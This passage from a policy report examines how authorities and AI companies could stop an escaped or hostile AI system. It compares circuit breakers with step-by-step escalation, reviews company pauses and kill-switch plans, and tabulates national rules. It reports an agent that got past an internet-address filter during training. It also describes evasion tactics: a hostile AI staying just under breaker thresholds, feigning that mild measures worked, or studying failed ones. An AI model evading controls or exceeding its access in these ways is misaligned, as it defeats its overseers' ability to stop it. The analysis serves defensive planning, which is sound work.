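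The official would still need an estimate of the harm, and early in an incident that estimate might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A recently escaped system may have done no damage yet. If officials compare the response only with the damage so far, they will choose a mild measure and end up choosing severe ones later. They should compare it with the damage they expect if they do nothing, though that comparison is harder to defend to a judge or the public.

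### Circuit breakers and step-by-step escalation

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between automatic circuit breakers and step-by-step escalation, in which people try a mild measure first and move to a stronger one if it fails.

Escalation keeps people in charge and avoids unnecessary damage, but each step takes time. Suppose officials have four measures and need a day to approve each one and another day to see whether it has worked. If the first three fail, they approve the fourth on day 7 and learn the result on day 8, too late for the seven-day window. A hostile AI could also study the three failed measures, or pretend that a mild measure had worked so that officials wouldn't try the next one.

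A circuit breaker could act within seconds, but nobody would have time to check first whether the alarm was real. If 1,000 data centres each had one, and each was triggered by mistake once every five years, there would be 200 false alarms a year. Companies could probably tolerate that if each one cut a site's outside connections for an hour. A breaker that cut a whole country's electricity by mistake once every five years would be unacceptable.

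Circuit breakers are best for measures that are mild, quick and easy to reverse, while people should make the decisions that could kill someone. But an AI may find out the limit that triggers a breaker. If the breaker acts when a site sends out more than 500 gigabytes an hour, the AI can send 450. Engineers could keep the exact limit secret or vary it, but that only helps if the AI can't read the breaker's settings.

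Stock exchanges combine the two approaches. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% in a day, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. People agreed on these steps in advance, so nobody has to decide anything during a panic. A data centre could copy this by slowing large transfers at the first limit, cutting outside connections at the second and switching off the machines at the third. Unlike traders, who want the exchange to keep working, a hostile AI would look for a way around every limit.

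### What AI companies have done

OpenAI's rule requires staff to pause any activity they can't clear as a false alarm within 30 minutes. It is short, but it has most of the parts of a playbook. The important change is that a run should now stop when staff are unsure, whereas in June the run continued.

On 19 July the new rule would have required a pause about five hours before responders began stopping the tests. It might not have helped on 27 June, when the staff on call understood the alert but misjudged how serious it was. They might have called it a false alarm, depending on what OpenAI means by the term. If it includes accurate alerts that seem harmless, staff could make the same mistake again, in half an hour instead of a day.

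Axios reports that Anthropic has put more work into checking whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdown. Its system can flag suspicious behaviour, hold up risky actions and alert people. This priority makes sense given how many simulated attacks the monitor missed, since automatic shutdown is useless if the monitor doesn't detect the attack, but it leaves more of the response to people.

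Both companies have also shown that they can stop their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It announced the pause on 18 August, 30 days after the alert of 19 July, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

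OpenAI stopped work again in September. According to a Press Trust of India report, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can give up weeks of valuable work when it is worried. They also suggest how long stopping takes in practice. In July OpenAI took about four days to report a full shutdown of the models involved, and it had missed one. In September it took up to five days to extend the stop from one run to the rest. Each company was dealing with its own machines and staff, and with agents that weren't hiding copies elsewhere. A hostile AI on other people's machines would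 take longer to stop, and a pause in training doesn't by itself switch off a finished model that customers are using.

The companies also chose when to stop and when to restart. A developer that was losing money or racing a rival could have decided differently, and it isn't clear that any American official could have overruled it in time.

### Checking the plans

| Document | Trigger | Decision-maker | Steps | People and equipment | Rehearsal |
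| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US national cyber plan | Six levels of severity | A coordination group | Which agency leads | Federal staff, but no AI switch | Cyberattacks in general |
| US guidance on training and testing AI | Signs of compromise | Each organisation chooses | Yes, in outline | Each organisation supplies them | Tests of recovery advised |
| China's emergency system | Four levels; AI triggers unfinished | State authorities | General phases | Broad state powers | None published for AI |
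| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Serious threat to welfare | Ministers | None for AI | Power to take property | None published for AI |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | The Commission, for access to the market | Reporting and withdrawal | Mostly the company's own | None published for AI |
| Somani and colleagues | Recommended, not set | Not named | Yes, in outline | Not assigned | Recommended |
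| Apollo Research | Degrees of loss of control | Not named | Mostly prevention | Not assigned | None |
| Gruetzemacher | Harm comparable to the response | Not named | Three classes | Not assigned | None |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Alert from a monitor | Responders on duty | Pause the activity | OpenAI's staff and machines | None published |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | Four kinds of incident | Secretary of homeland security | Order, confirmation, inspection | The company's own switch | Not required |

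OpenAI's rule is the most complete, but it applies only within OpenAI. The government documents apply more widely, but they become vague around the steps that require someone to physically act on a machine. A government could fill many of the gaps without a new law. For example, it could ask each large data centre to name a person who can cut the power at night, then call that person once a month to check that they answer.

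Emergency plans are weakest on rehearsal, and ordinary businesses are no better prepared. A Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, published in July 2026 and cited by ITPro, found that 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, a software company, had forecast 60%.

Some of those organisations may have a working switch that they have never tried. They would also need to know what else stops when they use it. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that businesses should list which processes depend on which models, and that smaller companies are especially likely to rely on a single model. The AI Kill Switch Act suggests moving such users to a backup system or an earlier version of the same model. An earlier version would probably keep the company operating, but it would have the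 same fault if the fault came from training that both versions shared.
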